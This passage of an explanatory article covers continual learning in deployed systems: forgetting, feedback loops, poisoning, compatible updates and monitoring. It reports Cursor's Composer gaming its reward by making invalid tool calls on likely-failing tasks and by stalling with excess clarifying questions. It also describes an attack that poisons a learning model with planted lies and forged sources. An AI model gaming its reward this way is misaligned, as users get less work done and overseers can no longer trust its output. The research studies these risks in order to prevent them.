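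This calculation works only on suggestions that the current version made. After each change, the company has to release the new version and collect users' reactions before it can take the next step. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours. Releasing a version is therefore part of the training, whereas developers normally finish training a model before users get it.

The company reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about the same number from each (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the gain in acceptance rate would then have come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

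Jain doesn't mention anyone reviewing each version, so Tab seems to be a case of live learning. Its mistakes usually do little harm, because a programmer can read a suggestion before accepting it. But the reward measures acceptance rather than correctness, so if a programmer accepts code with a subtle bug, the model becomes more likely to suggest similar code. The bug may not show up until weeks later.

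### Lyft's matching system

Behdin and colleagues call Lyft's matching system the first documented case of a ride-hailing service using reinforcement learning to keep updating itself in use. Each match moves a driver to another part of the city, which affects which matches are possible next. A concert or large conference can also change demand in ways that earlier data did not cover.

Besides the extra revenue, Lyft reported that drivers completed millions more rides a year and that pickup times improved. Its engineers still found that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

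Nobody checks each match between a driver and a passenger the way a programmer checks a code suggestion, so Lyft depends on measurements to find failures. Average pickup times can improve while passengers in one district wait longer, and a driver who sees only her own trips is unlikely to notice.

### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens because the same weights serve old and new tasks. Suppose *L*ₒ is a model's loss on old cases and *L*ₙ its loss on new ones. A small training step on the new cases changes the old loss by about

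−*η* ∇*L*ₒ · ∇*L*ₙ.

The gradients ∇*L*ₒ and ∇*L*ₙ are the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If they point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step also helps on old cases. If they point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and the step makes the model worse on old cases. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it minimises only *L*ₙ.

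Live learning makes the problem worse when some kinds of cases stop arriving. If a readmission tool learns only from recent discharges, its training data would include few patients with influenza over the summer. Training on other patients could erase what it had learned about influenza just before winter, and the summer data would not reveal the loss.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting by teaching language models 20 invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After each fact, the researchers merged the new training into the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model before teaching it the next. Their questions tested whether the model could both recite a fact and use it, for example to explain how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

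A model trained on each fact as one repeated statement answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly after learning the twentieth. When trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. Three forms of distillation, in which a copy of the model without access to the fact is trained to imitate a copy with access, scored between 13% and 31%.

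A second experiment tested what determines whether the model retains a fact. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others, varying how they trained it at each stage. The table shows its accuracy on the first fact after all the training.

| | Ten later facts: repeated statement | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

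How long the model kept the first fact depended on how it learned the later ones. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. A developer who tests a model today cannot tell how long it will keep what it knows, because that depends on future training.

A model may retain traces of a fact even when it can't answer questions about it. One model trained with repeated statements still kept a median of 69% of the increase in likelihood that training had given to a statement of a fact, measured across facts on which it failed every question. Later training might enable the model to answer questions about some of these facts again, so a user could see an error disappear and return.

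The experiment was a hard test because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and most of the facts contradicted what they had learned earlier. Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training. *ESCROW* (2026) tested a similar precaution, storing past cases, on AI agents for office work over four successive 15-day periods of real feedback. Without the stored cases, success on old cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7 over the four periods. With them, it stayed near 0.84, and the agents did about equally well on new cases. The updates may not have changed any weights, but the results show that later updates can undo earlier fixes.

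Safety behaviour is also at risk, because developers teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and ordinary fine-tuning changes those weights again. The fall in the Thomson Reuters model's robustness score, described earlier, may be an example, although it is only one score for one model. A system that learns continuously from its own use could suffer such a loss without anyone intending it. For instance, a model rewarded only when users accept its code earns nothing for refusing to write malicious software, and few ordinary users would make a request that revealed the change.

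### When a model's errors become its training data

A system that learns from use needs a label for each case, such as whether the patient died. If the model's prediction affects what happens to the patient, it also affects the label. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied an especially harmful version of this loop. For example, a model might wrongly predict that a patient in intensive care is dying. If doctors move him to palliative care because of the prediction and he dies, the prediction appears correct in the record, and the next version of the model learns from it.

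Adam and colleagues call this *error amplification*. In their simulation, *y* is 1 if the patient would have died with full treatment and 0 if not, while *ŷ* is the recorded outcome. When *y* = 1, *ŷ* is also 1. When *y* = 0, *ŷ* becomes 1 with probability *q* if the model raises a false alarm, and otherwise stays 0. The probability *q* allows for doctors who ignore the alarm and patients who survive anyway.

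A hypothetical example shows how misleading the records can become. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die with full treatment. The model raises an alarm for 60 of these and for 90 of the others, so only 40% of its alarms are right. If every false alarm leads to a death (*q* = 1), all 150 alarms look right in the records. If one false alarm in ten leads to a death (*q* = 0.1), 69 look right, or 46%. In both cases, a hospital that monitored the tool using its own records would see the alarms' accuracy appear to improve.

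The paper simulated yearly updates on intensive care records, assuming the worst case of *q* = 1. When a fifth of the patients who would have survived got a false alarm at the start, a neural network with four hidden layers got worse much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the false labels more closely. With half as many false alarms, model complexity made no clear difference.

Hospitals often try out a model in a *silent trial*, in which it makes predictions that doctors do not see. Such a trial cannot detect error amplification, because the predictions cannot change anyone's treatment. The false labels are also hard to find afterwards. On credit-risk data, none of the three detection methods tested did better than chance. On the hospital data, the best remedy was to exclude from later training every patient for whom the model had raised an alarm.

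The simulation assumes that doctors follow every false alarm and that every such patient dies, which is far too pessimistic for most hospitals. It therefore shows how the loop works but does not forecast the rate of decline. Correct alarms can also corrupt the labels, and this may be more common. If an alarm leads doctors to save a patient, he is recorded as having survived, and the next version may learn that patients like him are safe.

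*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) estimated this effect for CHARTwatch, a tool that has predicted deterioration on the wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. The study surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts, then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions about how often an alert prevents harm. The estimated loss in AUC was less than 2% for any one retraining, but the losses added up over time. Leaving patients who had an alert but no bad outcome out of the training data might reduce the problem, but it would also remove ordinary false alarms, the cases a developer would most like the model to learn from.

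Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that replacing a model that already guides treatment can make the new model's risk estimates wrong. Suppose a hospital discharges 100 similar patients, each with a 40% chance of readmission without support. It enrols anyone with a risk above 30% in a support programme that halves the risk, so only about 20 return. A new model trained on these records, without information about who was enrolled, gives such patients a 20% risk. They no longer get support, and about 40 of every 100 return.

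If the developer then retrains the tool on only the latest records, it again estimates a 40% risk, and the hospital resumes supporting these patients. The tool would be right about them in one version and wrong in the next, even though the patients had not changed. These are also the patients on whom the doctor would have most reason to trust the first version.

Missing feedback can also teach a system bad habits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases in Composer, a larger Cursor model that carries out programming tasks. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a garbled command to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was never penalized for them. In the second case, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking users more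 and more clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write.

Neither habit came from a lack of programming ability, and users of earlier versions would have had little reason to expect either one. Cursor found the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. It also runs automated tests before releasing each version of Composer, but these can catch only the problems they measure. Jackson and colleagues report that the loop still improved the product, with users keeping 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sending 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

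### False claims in the data stream

A system that learns from its users can learn from users who lie. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) point out in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that an attack on a locked model affects only individual answers, while an attack on a learning model can affect everything it does afterwards. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) recall a 2016 chatbot that learned from its users and was corrupted within a day.

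Some continual learning methods train only on surprising text, meaning text to which the model gives a low probability. This saves computation, because the model has already learned the rest. But a false claim about something the model has learned is always surprising. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested the consequences on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They gave the models a stream of true facts about invented people, mixed with false claims about those people and about real subjects the models had already learned. A model that trained on whatever was surprising came to assert 84–93% of all the false claims, and 99–100% of those about things it had already learned.

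The researchers then added three checks. First, a judge had to approve each claim. Second, a *prior-conflict* check held back claims that the original model confidently contradicted. The third check let a held-back claim through if a trusted source stated the same thing. The table gives results for the smallest model when lies made up 30% of the new facts and lies in the stream. The judge was simulated and was right 90% of the time, and half the claims had sources. "True updates" are facts that had changed since the model's original training.

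| Checks | Lies about known facts believed | True updates learned | New facts learned | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise only | 100% | 99% | 77% | 257 |
| Judge | 18% | 90% | 81% | 44 |
| Judge and prior conflict | 7% | 24% | 60% | 32 |
| Judge, prior conflict and sources | 9% | 62% | 72% | 24 |

The prior-conflict check blocked most lies about known facts, but it also blocked about three-quarters of true updates. It barely distinguished the two (AUC 0.53) because both contradict what the model has already learned. Using sources recovered many of the true updates, as long as nobody could forge the sources. When an attacker planted sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, 65 in every 1,000 learned claims were lies, compared with 41 for the judge alone.

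Real judges made different mistakes from the simulated one. One 14-billion-parameter language model accepted only 5.9% of lies about known facts, but it rejected every true new fact that had no source. It also rejected 70% of true updates that had a source, even though it was instructed to treat the source as correct. A system with such a judge would learn few lies but remain out of date about much that had changed.

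Metales and Grabenheinrich built a regression test as their main safeguard. It undid an update if the model got worse on a set of unrelated facts. The most worrying result for monitoring is that the test barely reduced the share of lies when the judge was right 60% of the time. Lies made up 22.0% of the learned claims with the test and 22.2% without it. The test also cut the share of new facts learned from 60% to 46%, because undoing an update discarded true claims along with false ones. A lie about one fact barely changes a model's answers about others, so a general test can miss it. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest that tests on facts close to each new claim might work better, but they did not try this.

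### Copies that drift apart

Hatherley and Sparrow argue that earlier discussions focused on how one system changes over time and paid too little attention to synchronic variation, the differences between copies that each learn at their own site. Copies at different hospitals can diverge because the hospitals differ in their patients, in how staff use the tool and in which data they record. Implanted devices could also diverge, because each learns from one patient's body.

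When copies of a system diverge, their failures become harder to find as well as harder to learn. If 200 hospitals use the same locked tool, their doctors can pool reports and discover a failure that any one hospital would see only once a year. If the tool has become 200 different models, a report from one hospital may not apply to the others. Having more copies also makes it more likely that at least one develops a serious fault. If each of 200 copies independently had a 1% chance of a serious fault in a year, the chance of at least one would be 87%.

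Local learning can benefit patients whom a general model serves badly, because a copy can adapt to them. It also raises a question of fairness, because the quality of patients' care may come to depend on which copy their hospital uses. Doctors might try to steer their own copy by choosing which data to enter, much as people try to influence their Netflix recommendations.

*Federated learning* can keep the copies identical. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, shares only the resulting changes to the model, and receives the same combined version as every other hospital. Doctors could again pool what they know about its failures. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that this requires expensive computing equipment and standard data formats, and that hackers could attack an implant that sends and receives updates. A shared model may also work less well for some local patients, and a fault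 in it reaches every hospital at once. The copies would still change over time, possibly faster than clinicians can adapt.

### Loops that stayed stable

Live learning doesn't always make a system worse on old cases. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) retrained a fault detector on a mixture of old and new examples after its data had changed. The detector's F1 score rose from 0.52 to about 0.65 on the new data and from 0.64 to 0.69 on the old data. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faults the detector catches, and a perfect detector scores 1. The expert labels were simulated, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with experts who make mistakes.

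*Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance* (2026) compared an adaptive system for industrial maintenance with one that followed fixed adjustment rules and with a carefully tuned static model. The adaptive system had a higher F1 score than the rule-based one on both boilers (0.487 against 0.449) and wind turbines (0.957 against 0.935). On the boiler data, though, its accuracy was about the same as the static model's.

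*Continual Learning at the Edge* (2025) tested a continually learning model on data from Quescrem, a Spanish cheese maker. When the model raised an alarm, the product was defective 81% of the time, and when it raised none, the product was sound 76% of the time. These figures show that such a model can run in a factory, but not that it works better than a fixed one.

Whether frequent updates harm a model can depend on which data each update uses. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, update frequency made no significant difference to the model's final performance when each update used all the data collected so far. Frequent updates did more harm when each one used only a recent window of data, because corrupted labels then made up a larger share of the training set.

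All of these results are averages. A detector's F1 score on old data can stay at 0.69 while the faults it misses change, and a mechanic who had learned which faults it missed would need to know about the change.

### Fifty small updates

Even if each update changes little, the changes can accumulate. Suppose every update keeps 98% of the cases that the previous version got right, and that each case has the same chance of being lost, independently of what happened before. After 50 updates, the share of the originally correct cases that have stayed correct throughout is

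0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

After 50 updates, about 64% have been wrong at least once. That many updates would take more than 12 years on a quarterly schedule, but they take three or four days at the pace of Tab's loop.

Accuracy can stay constant during this time. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and each update breaks 2% of the correct cases and repairs 18% of the wrong ones. Each update then breaks 18 cases and repairs 18, so accuracy stays at 90%. But after 50 updates, the cases that the original version got wrong are hardly more likely to be wrong than any others. Knowing the original errors would barely help a user predict the current ones, and tracking accuracy would not reveal the change.

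The simple calculation may exaggerate how many cases go wrong, because it treats every case as equally fragile. Some cases lie close to the error boundary and may flip back and forth, while easy ones hardly ever change. If half the cases never changed and the other half each had a 96% chance of staying correct through an update, the first update would still keep 98% correct on average. After 50 updates, about 56% would have stayed correct throughout, instead of the 36% expected if every case had a 98% chance at each update.

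Losses can also share a cause, which violates the assumption that they are independent. In the experiment with invented facts, how the model learned later facts affected all the earlier ones together. A feedback loop can push errors in the same direction at every update, and one planted claim can corrupt every answer that depends on it. If an update makes a model fail on 2% of 1,000 cases it used to get right, those 20 cases might be unrelated, or they might be all the patients with one rare disease.

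## Training updates that keep earlier correct behaviour

Developers can slow this turnover by training each new version to keep more of the old version's correct answers. Some methods penalise new errors or train the new version to match the old version's outputs, while others limit how much the weights can change. These methods usually reduce accuracy, need more computing or make it harder for the model to learn new things.

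### A penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues add a term called *dissonance*, *D*, to the ordinary loss *L*, so that training minimises

*L* + *λD*.

For each training case, *D* equals *L* if the old version got the case right and zero if it got it wrong. The developer needs both the old version's answers and the correct ones, and chooses *λ* to set how much extra a new error adds to the loss. Suppose the new version predicts a 0.1 chance of readmission for a patient who was readmitted, giving an ordinary loss of 2.30. With *λ* = 1, the loss doubles to 4.60 if the old version got this patient right, and stays at 2.30 if the old version got the patient wrong.

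Bansal and colleagues also tried two penalties that encourage the new version to imitate the old one. *Imitation* dissonance measures the new version's loss against the old version's probability instead of the true outcome. *Strict imitation* does the same, but only for cases the old version got right. If the old version gave the readmitted patient a 0.6 chance of readmission, the new-error penalty pushes the new estimate towards 1, while both imitation penalties push it towards 0.6.

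Plain imitation can also preserve mistakes. Let *y* be the true outcome and *q* the old version's probability. For one case considered alone, the total loss is smallest when the new version's estimate is

(*y* + *λq*) ÷ (1 + *λ*).

If the patient was readmitted (*y* = 1) and the old version gave her a 0.1 chance of being readmitted, this estimate falls below 0.5 when *λ* exceeds 1.25. The new version then repeats the old mistake, even though its training data contain the right answer.

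Bansal and colleagues varied *λ* on their recidivism, credit and mortality datasets. With logistic regression, they could raise compatibility a fair amount before performance fell much, but further gains reduced performance more. The new-error penalty gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. They attribute imitation's weaker results to its copying the probabilities of a less accurate and poorly calibrated model. Their old version was trained on only 200 examples, so it was an unusually poor model to copy.

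### Copying the old version's successes

Imitation worked much better in Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, where the old image classifiers were about as accurate as the new ones. Their method, *focal distillation*, adds this penalty for each training image:

(*α* + *β* × [1 if the old version was right, otherwise 0]) × (distance between the two versions' outputs).

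With *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, training penalizes the new version on every example for differing from the old one, and weights that penalty six times as heavily on examples the old one got right as on those it got wrong.

The simplest test trained the same type of network twice on the same photographs. For ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, both runs started from random weights. For iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, both started from a network already trained on ImageNet. The table converts the results to shares of the photographs the old version classified correctly. "Extra weight" is a penalty of the same form as Bansal and colleagues' new-error dissonance.

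| Method | ImageNet: error rate | ImageNet: old successes lost | iNaturalist: error rate | iNaturalist: old successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 9.2% | 41.1% | 13.1% |
| Extra weight on old successes | 29.3% | 8.2% | 45.5% | 18.7% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 3.4% | 41.8% | 4.6% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 26.0% | 2.3% | 35.4% | 3.1% |

The extra weight helped slightly on one dataset and hurt on the other. Yan and colleagues found it hard to choose a *λ* that was large enough to matter without making the network memorise its training images. Focal distillation prevented well over half of the new errors and raised the error rate by less than one percentage point, but it needs careful tuning. With *β* = 20 on ImageNet, the network made more new errors than with ordinary training, and its error rate rose to 33.6%. Copying only the old version's successes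 (*α* = 0, *β* = 1) also worked poorly, so the most effective setting pulled the network somewhat towards the old version's mistakes.

Focal distillation helped less when the update added new categories. When the researchers went from 500 to 1,000 ImageNet categories, it reduced the loss of old successes only from about 10% to 9%.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for updates that add new categories. During training, the method adds a fixed bonus to the network's score for every new category. This makes the new categories easier to get right, so the network has to learn to separate the old ones by a wider margin. Developers remove the bonus when the model goes into use, which tilts its decisions in favour of the old categories. To keep the network from performing poorly on the new ones, the method also trains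 it to copy correct answers from a second model, which is trained from scratch on all the categories.

On ImageNet, this reduced the share of old successes lost from 12.3% to 8.2%, compared with 10.9% for a version of focal distillation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the share fell from 21.0% to 13.9%. On both datasets, the error rate fell by several points on the old categories but hardly changed overall. Accuracy on the new categories must therefore have fallen, making the model worse for users who needed them.

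### Averaging several models

Ensembles can also reduce new errors. They average the outputs of several networks, which cancels many of the mistakes that depend on a network's random starting weights. Yan and colleagues used 16 networks for the old version and another 16 for the new one. The two ensembles shared only their training data, yet they disagreed less than two single networks did.

Running 16 networks for every prediction takes about 16 times the computing, and the old version has to be an ensemble too. Later methods try to get the same benefit from one network. One method trains that network to match an ensemble's outputs. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models into a single model reduced new errors as well as the ensemble did. Both approaches still require training several models, but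 users need to run only one.

### Choosing a stable sequence of models

In hospitals, staff may care about why a model gives a prediction as well as whether it is right. Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, try to keep those reasons steady. They divide the data by date and train many candidate models for each stage, with each stage including all the data so far. An algorithm then picks one candidate per stage, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, to minimise the total change

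*d*(*f*₁, *f*₂) + *d*(*f*₂, *f*₃) + …

Every chosen model's loss must stay within a fraction *α* of the best candidate's loss at that stage. The distance *d* compares the models' coefficients for logistic regression, and for other models it can compare their structure or how much each input feature contributes to predictions. When new data arrive, the developer computes a new sequence and deploys its last model.

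The researchers tested this on data from 168,815 patients in a Connecticut hospital system, and on school portraits and news headlines. The hospital model predicted death or discharge to hospice care. With *α* = 0.02, boosted trees, the type of model the hospital used, changed 25% less between stages and lost 0.03% in performance. Logistic regression changed 61% less and lost 0.7%.

Bertsimas and colleagues summarise their results as a 30% gain in stability for a 2% loss in predictive power. In their detailed figures, about two-thirds of that loss comes from one neural network on the hospital data, which lost 15% of its predictive power at the loosest setting. At *α* = 0.05, the average stability gain was almost the same, and the average loss was only 0.6%.

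These gains do not measure how many new errors an update introduces. Models with similar coefficients often make similar predictions, but a small change in a coefficient can still change the prediction for every patient close to the decision threshold. Stable coefficients may help a doctor who has studied which features the model uses, but a doctor who has learned from experience that the model works on elderly patients needs its predictions for those patients to stay correct. The framework allows *d* to compare predictions, so a developer could in principle count new errors directly.

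### Compatible updates to language models

Companies often adapt a language model to one task by training a small adapter, such as LoRA, on top of it, and they have to train the adapter again when the base model changes. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) trains the new version's adapter further on the same task data to make it more compatible with the old version. Where the adapter already predicts the correct next word or word fragment, this training keeps its predictions close to the new version's. Elsewhere, it pulls them towards the old version's. Training needs both versions' outputs, but users run only one model.

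The table shows a selection of results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Update and test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, MUSCLE | Old successes lost, ordinary | Old successes lost, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.9% | 79.5% | 14.1% | 8.4% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 78.0% | 77.9% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
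| Llama 1 to 2, GSM8K | 33.1% | 36.7% | 34.7% | 31.0% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 48.2% | 50.7% | 19.6% | 13.9% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 30.0% | 27.0% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

MUSCLE reduced new errors most, by 41%, on an update that had barely changed accuracy. It also made that model more accurate, perhaps by combining what the two versions had learned. The higher accuracy explains only part of the reduction in new errors, since total errors fell by just 24%. When the old version was very weak, as Phi 1 was at mathematics, training the new version to copy it lowered accuracy by three points and prevented almost no new errors.

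These are small models from 2023 and earlier, and the method did not cover updates that change a model's vocabulary, such as the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Customers who use a commercial model through an online service may also lack access to the weights and word probabilities this training requires.

### Replay and weight protection

A developer who keeps training one model can also reduce forgetting directly with *replay*, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into the new data. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on 3,000 facts in six batches. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had initially learned from the first batch, compared with 84.8% when replay was used. Even with replay, it recalled only 31.0% of all the facts at the end, while a model trained on all of them at once recalled 61.2%.

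Replay protects mainly what the stored examples represent. If a hospital's sample leaves out patients with a rare disease, the replayed data won't keep the model from forgetting what it learned about them. Replay also requires the hospital to keep the records and have permission to reuse them.

*Elastic weight consolidation* needs no old records during the update. After the first round of training, the developer estimates an importance *F* for each weight, which is high if changing that weight would strongly affect the model's outputs. Later training minimises

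*L*ₙ + (*λ*/2) × the sum over all weights of *F* × (new weight − old weight)².

Here *L*ₙ is the loss on the new cases. The method lets unimportant weights change freely but limits changes to important ones. Another method, *learning without forgetting*, trains the updated model to match the old model's outputs on the new examples. A third, A-GEM, keeps a small store of old examples. When a training step would raise the average loss on a sample from that store, A-GEM removes the part of the step that would raise it.

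These methods can reduce forgetting, but none guarantees a limit on it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers therefore still have to re-validate the whole model after each update.

### A guaranteed limit on lost accuracy

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a region of weight settings in which the model is certain to stay good enough at its earlier task. In their experiments the region must satisfy

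average error rate on the earlier task ≤ *δ*, for every setting in the region.

The region gives each weight a lowest and a highest permitted value. To check it, software passes these ranges through the network and calculates the worst output they could produce for each held-out case. A case counts as safe only if the correct answer still scores highest in that worst output. A developer can then train on any data with any algorithm, as long as the final weights are moved back inside the permitted ranges.

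The held-out cases are only a sample, so the guarantee needs a margin for chance. For *N* random cases and a probability *b* of being wrong, the margin is

√(ln(1/*b*) ÷ 2*N*).

With 1,000 patients and *b* = 0.05, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. If 850 of them are safe, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that accuracy on such patients will stay above 81.1%. The patients have to be a random sample from the earlier task, so the developer can't hand-pick difficult ones.

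An accuracy guarantee alone only loosely limits new errors. Suppose the old version gets 900 of the 1,000 patients right and the developer guarantees at least 850. A new version could then make 150 errors, all on patients the old one got right. The range calculation gives more protection because all 850 safe patients stay correct under every permitted update. The new version can therefore make errors on at most 50 of the patients in this sample that the old one got right. A developer could also run the calculation on a new patient, without knowing the outcome, to see whether any permitted update could change the answer, though the paper does not test this use.

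The guarantee covers the earlier task as it was when the developer collected the sample. It does not hold if the mix of patients changes or a vaccine makes the same findings less dangerous. It can also be met when all the lost accuracy falls on elderly patients. The method can handle several tasks at once, so a developer could set a separate limit for elderly patients, but only after recognising that they need one.

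The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the model can learn anything new, since an update that changes nothing satisfies it. In one test with handwritten digits, a model confined to its region reached only 20% accuracy on the next task. This rose to 73% when the researchers used examples of that task in advance to decide which weights to leave free. Learning is harder still in large networks, because the calculated ranges widen from layer to layer and can leave the early layers almost frozen. For the larger image network, the researchers updated only the final layer after the first task, and in the language experiments they trained only a single layer on top of a fixed model.

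### Learning inside the rounding error

*In-Cell Learning* instead guarantees that an operator can always recover the exact released file. To save memory, developers often store each weight of a language model as one of 16 levels. If neighbouring levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2. The method moves a weight stored as 0.2 only within that interval, for example to 0.23, and stores the extra 0.03 in a separate file. Rounding the updated weight gives 0.2 again.

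The training formula keeps each weight within its interval, apart from limits of numerical precision. Liu and colleagues checked this on a model with 8 billion parameters. After each of six updates, all 6.9 billion weights covered by the method rounded back to their released values. In two earlier runs with a smaller model, one weight in 1.4 billion ended up outside its interval. An operator can undo an update exactly by subtracting it.

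The updated model still gives different answers, and Liu and colleagues state that they do not claim the release's validation applies to the updated model. Over the six updates, the 8-billion-parameter model's HellaSwag score fell by 13.7 points, and its scores on three other general tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another experiment, the researchers moved the weights back into their intervals after training had gone badly wrong. Every weight was then within its limits, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 2.1 million, compared with less than 30 for a working model in the same study.

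A hospital that checked only the released file would find it unchanged, although the model in use could be failing on different patients than before. The hospital would also have to track the separate update file and test the two files together.

The intervals also run out of room. With replay, the 8-billion-parameter model kept at least 92.8% of what it first learned from each earlier task, but it learned new tasks less and less well. In one run, its initial score on a new task fell from 0.761 to 0.376. To make room, the operator has to round the updated model into a new file, which the researchers did after every second task. Across their experiments, the rounding changed 1% to 35% of the stored values, so the original file could not serve as the reference forever.

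### When old behaviour should change

Training an update to keep earlier correct behaviour can slow the correction of old failures. Suppose the old readmission tool gets 900 of 1,000 training cases right. In ordinary training, the 100 failures make up 10% of the total weight. With *λ* = 1 they make up 5.3%, and with *λ* = 4 only 2.2%. If those failures are mostly patients with one disease, a more compatible update may keep making wrong predictions for these patients for longer.

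Compatibility with an older model can also preserve answers that are no longer right. A model trained before COVID-19 vaccination needed to change its risk estimates, and imitating the old version would have made that harder. The new-error penalty preserves fewer outdated answers, provided the developer uses recent outcomes to judge which of the old model's answers were correct.

When a new version can't give the right answer, Echterhoff and colleagues would prefer it to give the same wrong answer as before, because users may have learned how to deal with it. This only helps if users know about the mistake. In the earlier made-up example, the doctor caught 40 of the old tool's 50 errors. Repeating those 40 would cause her little trouble, but repeating the 10 she missed would harm the same kinds of patients again. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that their method could pass on the old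 model's biases, a risk they did not test.

A developer who knew which cases users trust the model to handle could apply the penalty only to those cases and let the model change on the rest. That would be closer to what Bansal and colleagues mean by local compatibility, but different users trust a system on different cases.

### Errors the training data don't show

A penalty acts only on the cases in the training data, and developers estimate its effect from a limited test set. If one patient in 500 is of a certain type, a test on 1,000 patients will include about two of that type. An update could preserve 99% of the earlier correct answers and still fail on every such patient. These studies mostly report how many new errors remain, not whether those errors form a pattern, and none tested whether people worked better with a model trained this way. The CAJA players who benefited from compatible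 updates were using an assistant whose errors the researchers had set by hand.

The methods also leave some drift when updates are frequent. If a compatibility method halved the 2% loss per update in the earlier 50-update example, about 39% of the originally correct cases would still go wrong at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), compared with 64% without the method. Comparing each update with the original version would limit the total drift, but what users had learned about later versions could still become outdated. A system like Cursor's Tab, which learns from what users accept, also has no reliable list of earlier successes to protect.

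## Detecting new failures while the system is running

No training method prevents every new error, so developers and hospitals also have to look for failures in systems already in use. The errors themselves are the most direct evidence, but this evidence often arrives late and covers only some cases. If the system changes often, a failure can appear and disappear before anyone has enough evidence to notice it.

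### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can follow several signals, most of which don't require anyone to find out the correct answers. For one of them, developers run every version of the system on a *reference set*, a fixed collection of labelled cases kept out of training.

| Signal | Needs new labels? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift: a change in the data the system receives | No | New errors on familiar inputs |
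| Output shift: a change in the mix of predictions | No | Errors that move between groups while the totals stay the same |
| Labelled errors | Yes | Failures on cases that nobody has labelled yet |
| User overrides | No | Errors that users accept |
| Flips between versions on a reference set | No | Kinds of case missing from the set, and changes in the world |

A common measure of input shift is the *population stability index*. It sorts cases into groups and adds up, over all groups,

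(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes investigating when the index exceeds 0.1 and retraining when it exceeds 0.2. These limits would miss many changes in small groups. If one type of patient doubled from 2% to 4% of all cases, the index would be only 0.014. The index would also miss an update that moves the error boundary, because such an update doesn't change the inputs.

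Missing and late data can give an earlier warning. In Kopanitsa's study of four unchanged hospital tools, these signals were available at the moment of each prediction and changed before or alongside calibration. They show that something is wrong with the data, but not which patients are getting wrong predictions.

Output shift is just as easy to measure. A hospital could track the share of patients its readmission tool marks as high risk. But if an update causes the tool to stop marking 20 elderly patients and start marking 20 younger ones, that share stays the same.

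Overrides arrive quickly, but they depend on users noticing errors. Kopanitsa's study found no clear association between staff responses to alerts and loss of calibration in the two tools that recorded those responses. Overrides can also rise for reasons other than model errors. *From model failure to system harm* notes that people accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. Overrides are least useful for detecting the failures that surprise users most. The doctor who has learned to trust the readmission tool on elderly patients, for example, won't override its new errors on those patients.

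Hospitals have long relied on complaints from users to find faulty models. Davis and colleagues would make relying on complaints a last resort, because patients may be at risk before anyone complains, and users who notice a failure may stop trusting the tool. Davis and colleagues still want hospitals to collect complaints, which can reveal problems that no automated measure covers, such as a prediction that now appears too late to be useful.

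### A control chart for errors

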